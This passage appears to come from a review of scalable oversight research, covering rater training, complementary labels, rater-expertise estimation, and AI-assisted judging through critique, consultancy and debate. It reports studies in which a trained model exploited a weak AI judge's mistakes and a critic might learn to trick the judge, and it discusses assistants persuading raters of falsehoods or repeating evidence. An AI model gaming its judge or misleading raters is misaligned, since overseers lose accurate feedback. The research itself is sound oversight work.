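Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the actions of someone who is still learning to get what he wants. In one example, a man is finding out which films he likes, and the observer sees what he watches but not how much he enjoys it. The results depend on how the person learns.

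The weaker assumption is that he has no regret in the long run, meaning that his average shortfall from always making the best choice falls towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as he does by recommending whatever kind of film he watched last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall exceeds his by at most 1. But the observer can't learn how he ranks the alternatives. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or like everything equally, and the difference will matter if there are no thrillers left.

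The stronger assumption is that he chooses each kind of film with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimated reward), that his estimates approach the true rewards, and that the observer knows β. The observer can then learn from his less favoured choices too. If β is 1 and he settles into watching 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, thrillers are worth log(60/30) = 0.7 more to him than comedies and log(60/10) = 1.8 more than documentaries.

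Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can estimate all the rewards this way, up to a constant, and they bound the error. If the man's own total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, so does the observer's, apart from a slowly growing factor. The average error per choice therefore shrinks to roughly a tenth after 100 times as many choices. The guarantee holds only after he has tried every option, and it is weaker when he rarely chooses some of them.

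These results concern actions, not comparisons, but a rater's judgement may also improve as she works. The man improves because he finds out how much he enjoyed each film. But a rater who recommends rest for a headache rarely finds out what happened to the patient, so she may keep making the same mistake.

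## Asking raters questions they can answer

To correct raters' mistakes after the fact, a developer needs a good account of what the raters believed. She can sometimes do without one by asking questions the raters can answer. For example, a non-specialist who can't tell which advice suits the man with the headache can still say which of two patients ended up healthier. A cardiologist may be able to rule out a heart problem even if he can't name the man's illness.

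### Fitting people to the preference model

Most researchers who study preference models look for a formula that matches how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead picked a formula and tried to get people to follow it. They used the delivery game again to try to change how people turned the values of things on the map into choices, without changing the values themselves. For each of three methods, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and left a comparison group alone.

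The simplest method was to show participants the numbers. One group saw each clip's partial return, labelled as its score. Another saw the best score possible from the start of the clip, the best score still possible after its moves, and the difference between them, which is the regret. Nobody told participants to use these numbers.

In the second method, participants learned to calculate one of the two measures, then practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on the last 12. The researchers also changed the question, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?", so the results combine the effects of the training and the new question.

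The third method changed only the question. The comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how many choices matched a rule that always picks the clip with the higher partial return, or the one with the lower regret. Each cell lists the comparison group first and the group that the researchers tried to influence second.

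| Method | People per group | Choices matching partial return | Choices matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% and 75.3% | 55.9% and 75.8% |
| Training, then the same game | 10 | 53.7% and 75.5% | 68.8% and 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% and 86.3% | 72.9% and 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% and 65.2% | 69.9% and 68.7% |

All four shifts towards partial return were statistically significant. For regret, the only significant effects came from showing the numbers and from training in the same game.

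Showing people the true regret is impractical, and the researchers present it only as a proof of concept. To calculate it, a developer needs the true reward function and the best course of action from every position. If she had both, she could train the agent without asking raters. In the headache example, she would have to tell the rater how far each answer fell short of the best one, which neither of them knows.

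Training is more practical, because a developer can teach people in a game whose rewards she knows and then ask them about a different task. Participants judged clips from a new game with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids and gold nuggets. Those trained to add up partial return kept doing so, but training in regret made no difference.

The researchers suspect fatigue. On seven-point scales, people trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and felt less able to work out the measure (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The comparison group already followed regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Another, simpler reason may be that partial return works the same way in any game, while working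 out regret requires finding the best route in the new one. Practice with a delivery van doesn't teach people that route, and a medical rater would have the same difficulty.

People seemed to like judging paths by regret even when they struggled to calculate it. They rated how often they agreed that the better path was the one their training favoured. Those trained to use regret averaged 6.6 out of 7, and those trained to use partial return averaged 4.8. The researchers suggest teaching people to estimate regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

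These groups were small and may have differed in more than their training. In the first training experiment, screening removed 9 of 19 recruits from the partial return group, and as many from the comparison group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game.

After people were trained in partial return, their choices fitted that model much better, but the reward functions learned from those choices led to poor driving. This was probably because the researchers had chosen clips at random, so too few ended early in the way the partial return model needs. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of the missing kind improved the results.

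Rewording a question is easy, but its effects are hard to predict. In the version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to where the van ended up. The wording unintentionally made people's choices fit the regret model significantly better. The researchers also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

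When a question is beyond raters' expertise, asking them about outcomes looks more promising than asking about decisions. A layperson knows that going blind is worse than an unnecessary blood test, but not how likely each is after a given piece of advice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement. A developer could ask laypeople about the outcomes and take the odds from medical records, but only where those records show what happened to similar patients.

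### Ruling out a wrong answer

Suppose a multiple-choice question lists four possible causes of a man's symptoms: giant cell arteritis, migraine, stroke and a dental abscess. A rheumatologist, a headache specialist, a stroke doctor and a dentist each know one of these conditions well. Perhaps none of them could choose confidently among all four, but each can say whether the symptoms fit the condition they know.

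In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such answers to estimate how often an AI system is right. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer is the condition in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no gives a complementary label, which marks one option as wrong.

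The developer then counts how often the system chose the option that the specialist ruled out. If the system is right, this never happens. If it is wrong, it chose one of the K − 1 wrong options, where K is the number of options. The specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of these, so the chance that it was the system's choice is 1 / (K − 1). Therefore

ruled-out rate = (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1)

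accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × ruled-out rate

If there are four options and specialists rule out the system's answer 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. Yin and colleagues write the same formula in terms of q, the share of answers that survive:

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With q at 90%, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, as before. They prove that the estimate is right on average. Without the correction, counting the answers that survive would give 90%.

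The method needs more labels, because learning that one option is wrong gives the developer less information than learning the correct answer. To get the same precision, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy times as many labels, where K is the number of options. For every 100 correct answers, that means 386 complementary labels with four options and an accuracy of 70%, or 7,100 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

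The researchers tested the formula on questions with known answers, using complementary labels generated by computer rather than by specialists. On a ten-option general knowledge test, the model GPT-5-nano answered 78.0% of the full set correctly. Estimates of this accuracy from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0%, with a typical error of about 8 points, compared with 2.4 points for 300 labels giving the correct answer. On a task of sorting Japanese company reports into 16 industries, the typical error was 16 points, which made the estimate nearly useless.

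Complementary labels were more useful as a supplement to correct answers. The researchers combined a few hundred correct answers with several times as many complementary labels, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. Over five tests, the combined estimate was off by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the estimate from correct answers alone.

They also used the labels to improve AI systems. They had two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, try different ways of prompting a language model and combining its answers, and scored each version with complementary labels. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, maths problems and the classification of medical abstracts. The researchers ran each search with both the raw survival rate and the corrected accuracy and reported whichever did better, which somewhat inflates the results. On the science questions,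 one program reached 47.2% with the raw rate and 42.4% with the correction. The correction can't change which of two versions scores higher on the same labels, so this difference must come from how the program used the scores, or from chance.

### When the formula misleads

The estimate is reliable only if the wrong options are ruled out at random. A developer might instead show a specialist all four options and ask for the most tempting wrong one. If the system is right 70% of the time and always chooses that option when it is wrong, specialists will rule out its answer 30% of the time, and the formula will give an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 10%. If specialists ruled out only absurd options, which the system never chose, the formula would give 100%. The developer can prevent both errors by choosing the specialist at random and asking only about that specialist's field.

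The specialists must also be right. If they never claim a case that belongs to another field, but wrongly reject one in five that belong to their own, about 6% of the complementary labels will rule out the correct answer. The estimated accuracy of a system that is equally accurate on all the questions then falls from 70% to 59%. The estimate would fall less for a system that made the same mistakes as the specialists, so the method could favour such a system. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy or biased complementary labels but do not test them.

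Finally, the correct answer must be on the list. If the man has a disease that no specialist recognises, all four will correctly say no, and any answer the system gives will be ruled out a quarter of the time. The formula will then give an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 25% on questions that the system always gets wrong. The method therefore suits problems that are too broad for any one expert better than problems that no expert understands. The researchers suggest tracing software faults, where the engineers responsible for each component can say that the fault isn't theirs.

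Complementary labels add nothing to an ordinary comparison between two answers, because ruling one out as the worse is the same as choosing the other. To benefit from them, a developer would have to show raters at least three answers, or ask about something with several possible values, such as the diagnosis behind the advice.

### Estimating expertise without an answer key

A developer would like to give more weight to labels from raters who know more. Testing what raters know requires questions with known answers. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each rater's expertise from the labels alone, while training a language model on those labels.

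Their method gives each rater a score β between 0 and 1 and assumes that

P(rater gives a label) = β × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K

A rater with β = 1 answers as the model would, and a rater with β = 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and all the scores together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

Suppose there are four options and the model gives a label only a 2% chance. If the rater's score is 0.9, the formula gives that label a probability of 4%, and training shifts the model towards it. If the score is 0.1, the probability is 23%, because a guesser could easily have picked that label, and the model hardly changes. Raters who often contradict what the model has learned from other raters get low scores, so their labels count for less.

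The researchers tested this on labels from real crowd workers, using language models with 250 million and 780 million parameters. To get a wide range of ability, they selected the workers who agreed most and least with the correct answers. On Wikipedia comments that might contain personal attacks, with one label for each comment, the smaller model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM, compared with 84.7% when training treated all workers alike. REALM beat every alternative on all three datasets with a wide range of ability, by 2.9 points on average. It made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

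When several workers had labelled each comment, training on the majority label was sometimes worse than training on every label. An older method, which estimates how often each worker confuses one label with another, did better than majority voting on these three datasets but worse than REALM. Majority voting and the older method both need several labels per item, while REALM needs only one.

### Why two options are harder

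The researchers also simulated raters with preset accuracy. On four tests with three to five options, a rater who was right 90% of the time scored between 0.81 and 0.99. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, such a rater scored only 0.28 when the other two raters were poor. Under the formula, a score of 0.28 corresponds to 64% accuracy.

Knowledge is harder to tell from luck when a question has fewer options. Suppose the model assigns 60% probability to an answer and the rater chooses it. With four options, this choice is 2.4 times as likely from a rater who chooses answers with the model's probabilities as from one who guesses at random. With two, it is only 1.2 times as likely.

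This is a problem for preference learning, because comparisons have two options. It is also hard to tell a guess from a close call, since a rater who splits evenly between two answers may be guessing, or the answers may be equally good. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test comparisons, but their formula extends to them easily. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is the same formula with β fixed at 0.9 for every rater. REALM would let β vary by rater.

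REALM still partly worked on two-option tests. On PIQA, it ranked the raters correctly and made the trained model much more accurate. One simulated rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary training on these labels taught the larger model to give wrong answers, and its accuracy fell to 26%. With REALM, it reached 76%, close to the 78% it achieved with correct labels.

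The labels alone could hardly have identified the one expert among raters who shared a misconception, since two raters who usually agree look more trustworthy than one who contradicts them. The language model probably already had enough physical common sense to distinguish the correct rater. It would not have this advantage on a question that was new to it as well.

The result also depended on how fast the scores could change during training. At three slower settings, the smaller model's accuracy was around 40%, worse than the 46% it reached with ordinary training, because it had learned the majority's errors before the scores could adjust. At the two fastest settings, its accuracy was about 66%. Without correct answers to check against, a developer would struggle to know which setting to use.

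A single score per rater is also crude, because a good cardiologist may know little about rashes. In another simulation, each rater was reliable on only one of three tests, and the method learned a separate score for each rater on each test. The larger model then reached 61% accuracy, compared with 55% for ordinary training. To use separate scores, the developer has to know which field each question belongs to. Even within one field, a rater who is good at easy questions may be wrong about hard ones.

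### When raters can't tell

Raters can also say when they don't know. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let people answer "can't tell" but discarded those answers before fitting the reward functions. In the first training experiment, the untrained group gave this answer 27 times in 500 comparisons. People trained in regret gave it 9 times and people trained in partial return 3 times. The rate of "can't tell" answers therefore gives some information about how well people could answer their question, although few people took part.

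"Can't tell" does not mean the same as a tie. Suppose 100 raters compare answer A, which sends the man to his doctor within the week, with answer C, which sends him for care today. Thirty prefer C, ten prefer A and sixty can't tell. The developer could handle the sixty in several ways:

| What happens to the 60 raters who can't tell | Share counted for C | Reward lead for C |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discards their answers | 75% | 1.1 |
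| The developer counts them as ties | 60% | 0.4 |
| They have to choose, and 45 pick the calmer A | 45% | −0.2 |

Counting abstentions as ties treats ignorance as evidence that the answers are about equally good. Raters who are forced to choose go by tone. Discarding abstentions works best here, but only because the forty raters who answered included more people who knew. If the raters who understood the difficulty had abstained and the overconfident ones had answered, discarding the abstentions would have left the worst labels.

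Discarding the questions that specialists can't answer also distorts estimates of accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Its true accuracy is 70%. If specialists can answer all the easy questions but only half of the hard ones, and the developer discards the rest, the system will appear to be 77% accurate.

Keeping the "can't tell" answers would show the developer which questions need a specialist, more time or different wording. She could also train the reward model to predict how often raters can't tell, and treat its scores with caution when the predicted rate is high. Yin and colleagues mention uncertain answers only as a kind of noise, and REALM's formula doesn't include them.

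Throwing away every comparison that raters can't judge may do the most harm during training, because nothing in the data then discourages the system from producing outputs that they can't judge. Wen and colleagues found that programs became harder to read after RLHF, and some raters might honestly say that they can't tell whether such a program is better. Counting that answer slightly against the program would reward the system for writing code that people can check. It would also penalise correct programs that are hard to follow for good reason, so the developer would have to decide how much quality to give up for outputs that raters can assess.

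Abstention helps only when raters know the limits of their knowledge. A rater who is certain that the man has a tension headache will not say that she can't tell.

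## Helping raters judge with AI assistance and debate

A rater who is wrongly certain that a headache is harmless needs someone to tell her what she has missed. Researchers have tried using AI systems for this. These systems may have more medical knowledge than she does, but they can also mislead her.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Most of these methods assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even if solving it would take them an hour. Medical advice is harder for an untrained rater to check, but an assistant can narrow what she has to check. If it tells her that jaw pain can be a sign of giant cell arteritis, she can look up that one fact, which she would not otherwise have known to look for.

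Language models also seem to be better at checking answers than producing them on some tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the stronger models solved 60% to 74% of a set of programming problems and logic puzzles, and correctly judged whether an answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. These figures are comparable because a model that approved all its own answers would have scored 60% to 74% on the second task.

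Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Sinha and colleagues that language models often can't show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they can write a correct one. A model can write a program using any one method it understands, but to show that someone else's program is wrong, it has to follow an unfamiliar method and find the rare case where that method fails.

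### Critique, consultancy and debate

Suppose a rater has to choose between answer A, which tells the man with the headache to see his doctor within the week, and answer C, which tells him to get care today. She leans towards A because C seems alarmist.

The simplest kind of help is critique. An AI system lists the faults in answer A, such as failing to account for the jaw pain. The rater checks the points that seem important and then chooses. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, earlier studies found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the models sometimes invented problems.

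In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that the researchers have assigned to it, usually at random. If it has to defend A, it might say that most headaches are harmless and that jaw pain usually comes from the teeth. The rater can often ask questions before she decides. Researchers use consultancy for comparison, not as a proposed way to supervise AI. They want to see what happens when a persuasive adviser may be wrong and nobody contradicts it.

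Debate adds an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, and a typical version works like this:

1. One adviser has to defend A and the other has to defend C.
2. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. The first says that a week is a normal wait for a headache. The second says that a new headache with jaw pain at this age may be giant cell arteritis, which can cause blindness.
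3. Each reads the other's argument and replies. The first says that the disease is rare. The second says that an unnecessary visit costs the man an afternoon, while waiting could cost him his sight.
4. The rater looks up anything she doubts, if the rules allow it, and picks an answer.

Developers train the advisers by rewarding the one that wins. They hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that both advisers learn to make honest arguments where they can. The rater has to decide whether a small chance of blindness justifies a trip to hospital, rather than diagnose the man herself. A layperson can do that if the facts in front of her are true.

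Some experiments let the advisers choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, a single adviser argues for the answer it selects as correct, which is much closer to how people use a chatbot.

### Sandwiching

To test whether these methods help, researchers need questions that the raters can't answer but someone else can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task as well as they can without help from the experts, who score the results at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

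Anthropic ran a simplified version in 2022, in a study led by Samuel Bowman. People answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about short stories of around 5,000 words, which people had only five minutes to read. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
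|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, using the best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the chatbot together did better than either did alone. But only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group for beating the chatbot unaided. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do when supervising a system on unsolved questions.

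The help also made people overconfident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. When the group's combined confidence in an answer reached 99%, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot about an exam question were less likely to get it right. They may have sent more messages because the question was harder. But the finding suggests that the benefit of using the chatbot may not have come from skilful questioning. People could have got much of that benefit by answering the questions they knew and copying the chatbot's answers to the rest.

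Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others. She will score 55%. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer, then copying it when she is unsure gives her

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%

These invented figures are close to the real ones, and they don't require her to be able to tell when the chatbot is wrong. The method would stop helping once the chatbot knew everything she knew. This explanation doesn't account for the results on the stories, though. Checking an answer there really was easier than producing one, because people asked the chatbot for a quotation that supported its answer and then searched for it in the text.

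### People judging debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten unfamiliar scientific topics, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Each participant saw two statements, one true and one false, and said which they believed. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. Another group questioned a single consultant, which argued for either the true statement or the false one.

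In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. They could question AI advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

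| Study and method | Number of judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In the first study, the improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028). Nineteen people changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed the other way. After consultancy, 16 changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points after debate.

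The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker than these figures suggest. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. By the end it was nine points ahead, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. With 92 people, a score of 57.6% is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among the 45 people who began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody had ever achieved controlled fusion. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant. Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a related pair of statements that the advisers had not discussed. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

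Combining people's answers helped more. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into groups of three after the fact and took the majority view in each group. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), although it made them more confident.

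In the COVID-19 study, the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy was significant, but most of it came from people with mainstream views. They were right 71.1% of the time after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptical participants were right 69.0% of the time after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be chance (p = .2). The 448 judgements of each kind came from only 68 people, so they contain less independent information than 448 judgements from different people would.

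Rahman and colleagues also recorded which side each consultant took, and the results show how strongly a single adviser can influence people. When participants started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% were still right at the end. When participants started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% ended up right.

That influence makes consultancy easy to beat. The consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a person who always followed them would be right only about half the time. A real assistant may be right 75% or 95% of the time, and a person who always copies it will be right just as often. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which people supervising a modern frontier model did better with any such method than with open consultancy.

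### Trusting the assistant too much

Confirmation bias and automation bias could both affect raters who have an assistant. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and to pay too little attention to evidence that it isn't. A rater who has seen a chatbot's answer and knows that the chatbot is usually right is exposed to both.

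Recchia and colleagues tested simple remedies in two experiments, using questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI system, which was right 75% of the time, was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always copying the model's original answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options, a very short debate. That half were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments did help people when the model was wrong.

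The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, spending around 20 minutes per question on online research after reading GPT-4's answer. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten more people who did the research without any AI help also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

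On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, including claims that did not settle the question. GPT-4's suggestions may also have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

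Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the model's, and some in the second also received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but neither precaution solved the problem. Even participants who received the bonus became more confident in wrong answers. Another possible precaution is to hide which answer the model prefers, as a debate between assigned sides can do, but raters may guess the preference. For example, a person assessing whether a highly capable system is safe probably knows that the system will say it is, and may be inclined to believe it.

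### AI judges and rewards for stronger models

People are too slow to judge every output during training, so developers would like AI systems to judge debates too. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to eight models, all less capable than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other five models showed no significant change. The results were again mixed when the researchers told the models to start with a particular belief, true or false.

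Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human participants, and most of the models had little to gain because they already had the facts. These results therefore do not show that people are better judges than models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a different form of debate on harder questions. A strong model answers a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argues for its answer. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is right. The paper compares this method with open consultancy, which leaves out the critic. Neither method forces a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

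The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
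| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The first figure falls to 7.3 with simpler instructions for the judge but remains significant. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

In those three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the unaided judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed with gpt-oss, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could measure whether it is more accurate than the unaided judge and whether the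 judge checks what it says.

In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as with the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique may therefore work as well as a full debate for labelling, and cost less.

Better labels don't guarantee a better system, because training pushes the model towards answers that the judge gets wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this on maths problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human rater. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate throughout training, and the model became better at maths. Debate recovered 45% of the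 performance gap, presumably the gap between training on the weak judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers.

But the critic was also learning, so it could come to exploit the judge instead of finding real errors. The researchers warn that this is likely unless developers constrain what the two players can do. They could measure the problem because a computer can check the answers to maths problems. Without checkable answers, a developer might not notice that the critic had started winning by tricking the judge.

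### Convincing falsehoods and repeated evidence

Training can make models better at persuading raters of falsehoods, and a more capable adviser may be more persuasive even without such training. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. Because the consultants argued for a wrong answer half the time, this made the judges less accurate.

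Debate is supposed to prevent this by having an equally capable adviser argue against the falsehood. That adviser still has to find the flaw and explain it in terms the rater can follow. Suppose one adviser gives a forty-step argument that a drug is safe. The other may be sure the conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step fails, so the rater will see a detailed argument and only a vague objection to it. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They have designed forms of debate that should reduce it in theory, but the experiments described here did not test them.

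Raters can also go wrong when every statement is true, if they count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a rater thinks the man is equally likely to have a tension headache or something worse. An assistant then shows her three articles that support a tension headache, each twice as likely to exist if that diagnosis is right. If the articles are independent, the odds of a tension headache become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, and she should be 89% sure. If all three repeat the same leaflet, the odds are only 2 to 1, and she should be 67% sure. An assistant rewarded for her approval has an incentive to show her all three even when they repeat the same leaflet.

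An opponent could point out that the articles share a source. But if both advisers are copies of one model, they may have learned the same mistake from the same texts, and then neither will mention it. Asking more copies to judge does not help much either. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to start with true beliefs and others with false ones, then had panels of seven discuss each debate. The accuracy of single-model panels went from 50.9% to 48.1% during the discussion, which could be chance. In these panels, judges in a minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models with different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

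Different models may still share errors, since developers train them on much of the same text. A developer can measure how often two models make the same mistake on questions with known answers. Shared mistakes that no expert has discovered are much harder to detect.

### When the gap in ability grows

The experiments so far used judges who were somewhat less capable than the advisers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had many pairs of language models play debater and judge, and the judge won if it picked the correct side. They compared the results with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena Elo rating. A model rated 400 points below another should win about one in eleven comparisons against it.

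On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges won more often, while more capable debaters did not fool them more often. This is encouraging because it suggests that better debaters do not automatically defeat a judge. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard. The better judges may simply have known more of the answers, which would not help them with questions new to everybody.

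Engels and colleagues also considered supervision in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two stages that each work 80% of the time both work only 64% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, they calculated that the best arrangement of debates would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who picked sides at random. As the gap grows further, the estimate falls towards 50%.

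These are projections from fitted curves, not results from an actual chain of models, and they treat the stages as independent. A real chain could do worse if one flawed model passed its errors to the next. The researchers also asked ordinary models to argue for a side instead of training them to win.

A small gap between critic and judge can also be a problem, because a critic no better than the judge has nothing to add. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at intermediate gaps, although they did not vary the gap systematically. Their human participants, who probably faced the largest gap, improved, but the weakest models and Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

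### Dividing the work between people and AI

Some safety researchers propose dividing judgements between people and AI systems according to what each does well. People can also have AI assistance on the ones they keep. Suppose an AI rater is right 90% of the time on factual comparisons, where people are right 70% of the time, and that people are right 80% of the time on the rest, where the AI rater manages 60%. If 60% of the comparisons are factual, then

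AI rater alone = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78%

people alone = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 74%

divided perfectly = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86%

According to Recchia and colleagues, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments found that teams of people and AI systems did worse on average than whichever member was better alone. Teams tended to do better than either member when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This suggests that people often overruled the AI when they should not have. If so, sending each comparison to either a person or the AI may work better than asking them to agree.

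The developer then needs to know which rater to trust on each comparison. Raters' confidence helps somewhat. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate got 61% of all their answers right, and 75% of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But they were that confident in only about a quarter of their answers.

People are a more natural choice for answering questions about values. An AI rater might estimate the chance that the man has giant cell arteritis, and a person might decide whether that chance justifies alarming him. Evidence about what people want ultimately comes from people. But they can be inconsistent, and a good enough model might predict their considered judgement better than a hurried rater could give it.

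The division is hard to maintain in practice. If the AI rater reports a 1% chance when the true figure is 20%, the person will make a reasonable decision based on false information, and no one will be able to detect the error from her answer.

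## Training on weak labels and relying on generalisation

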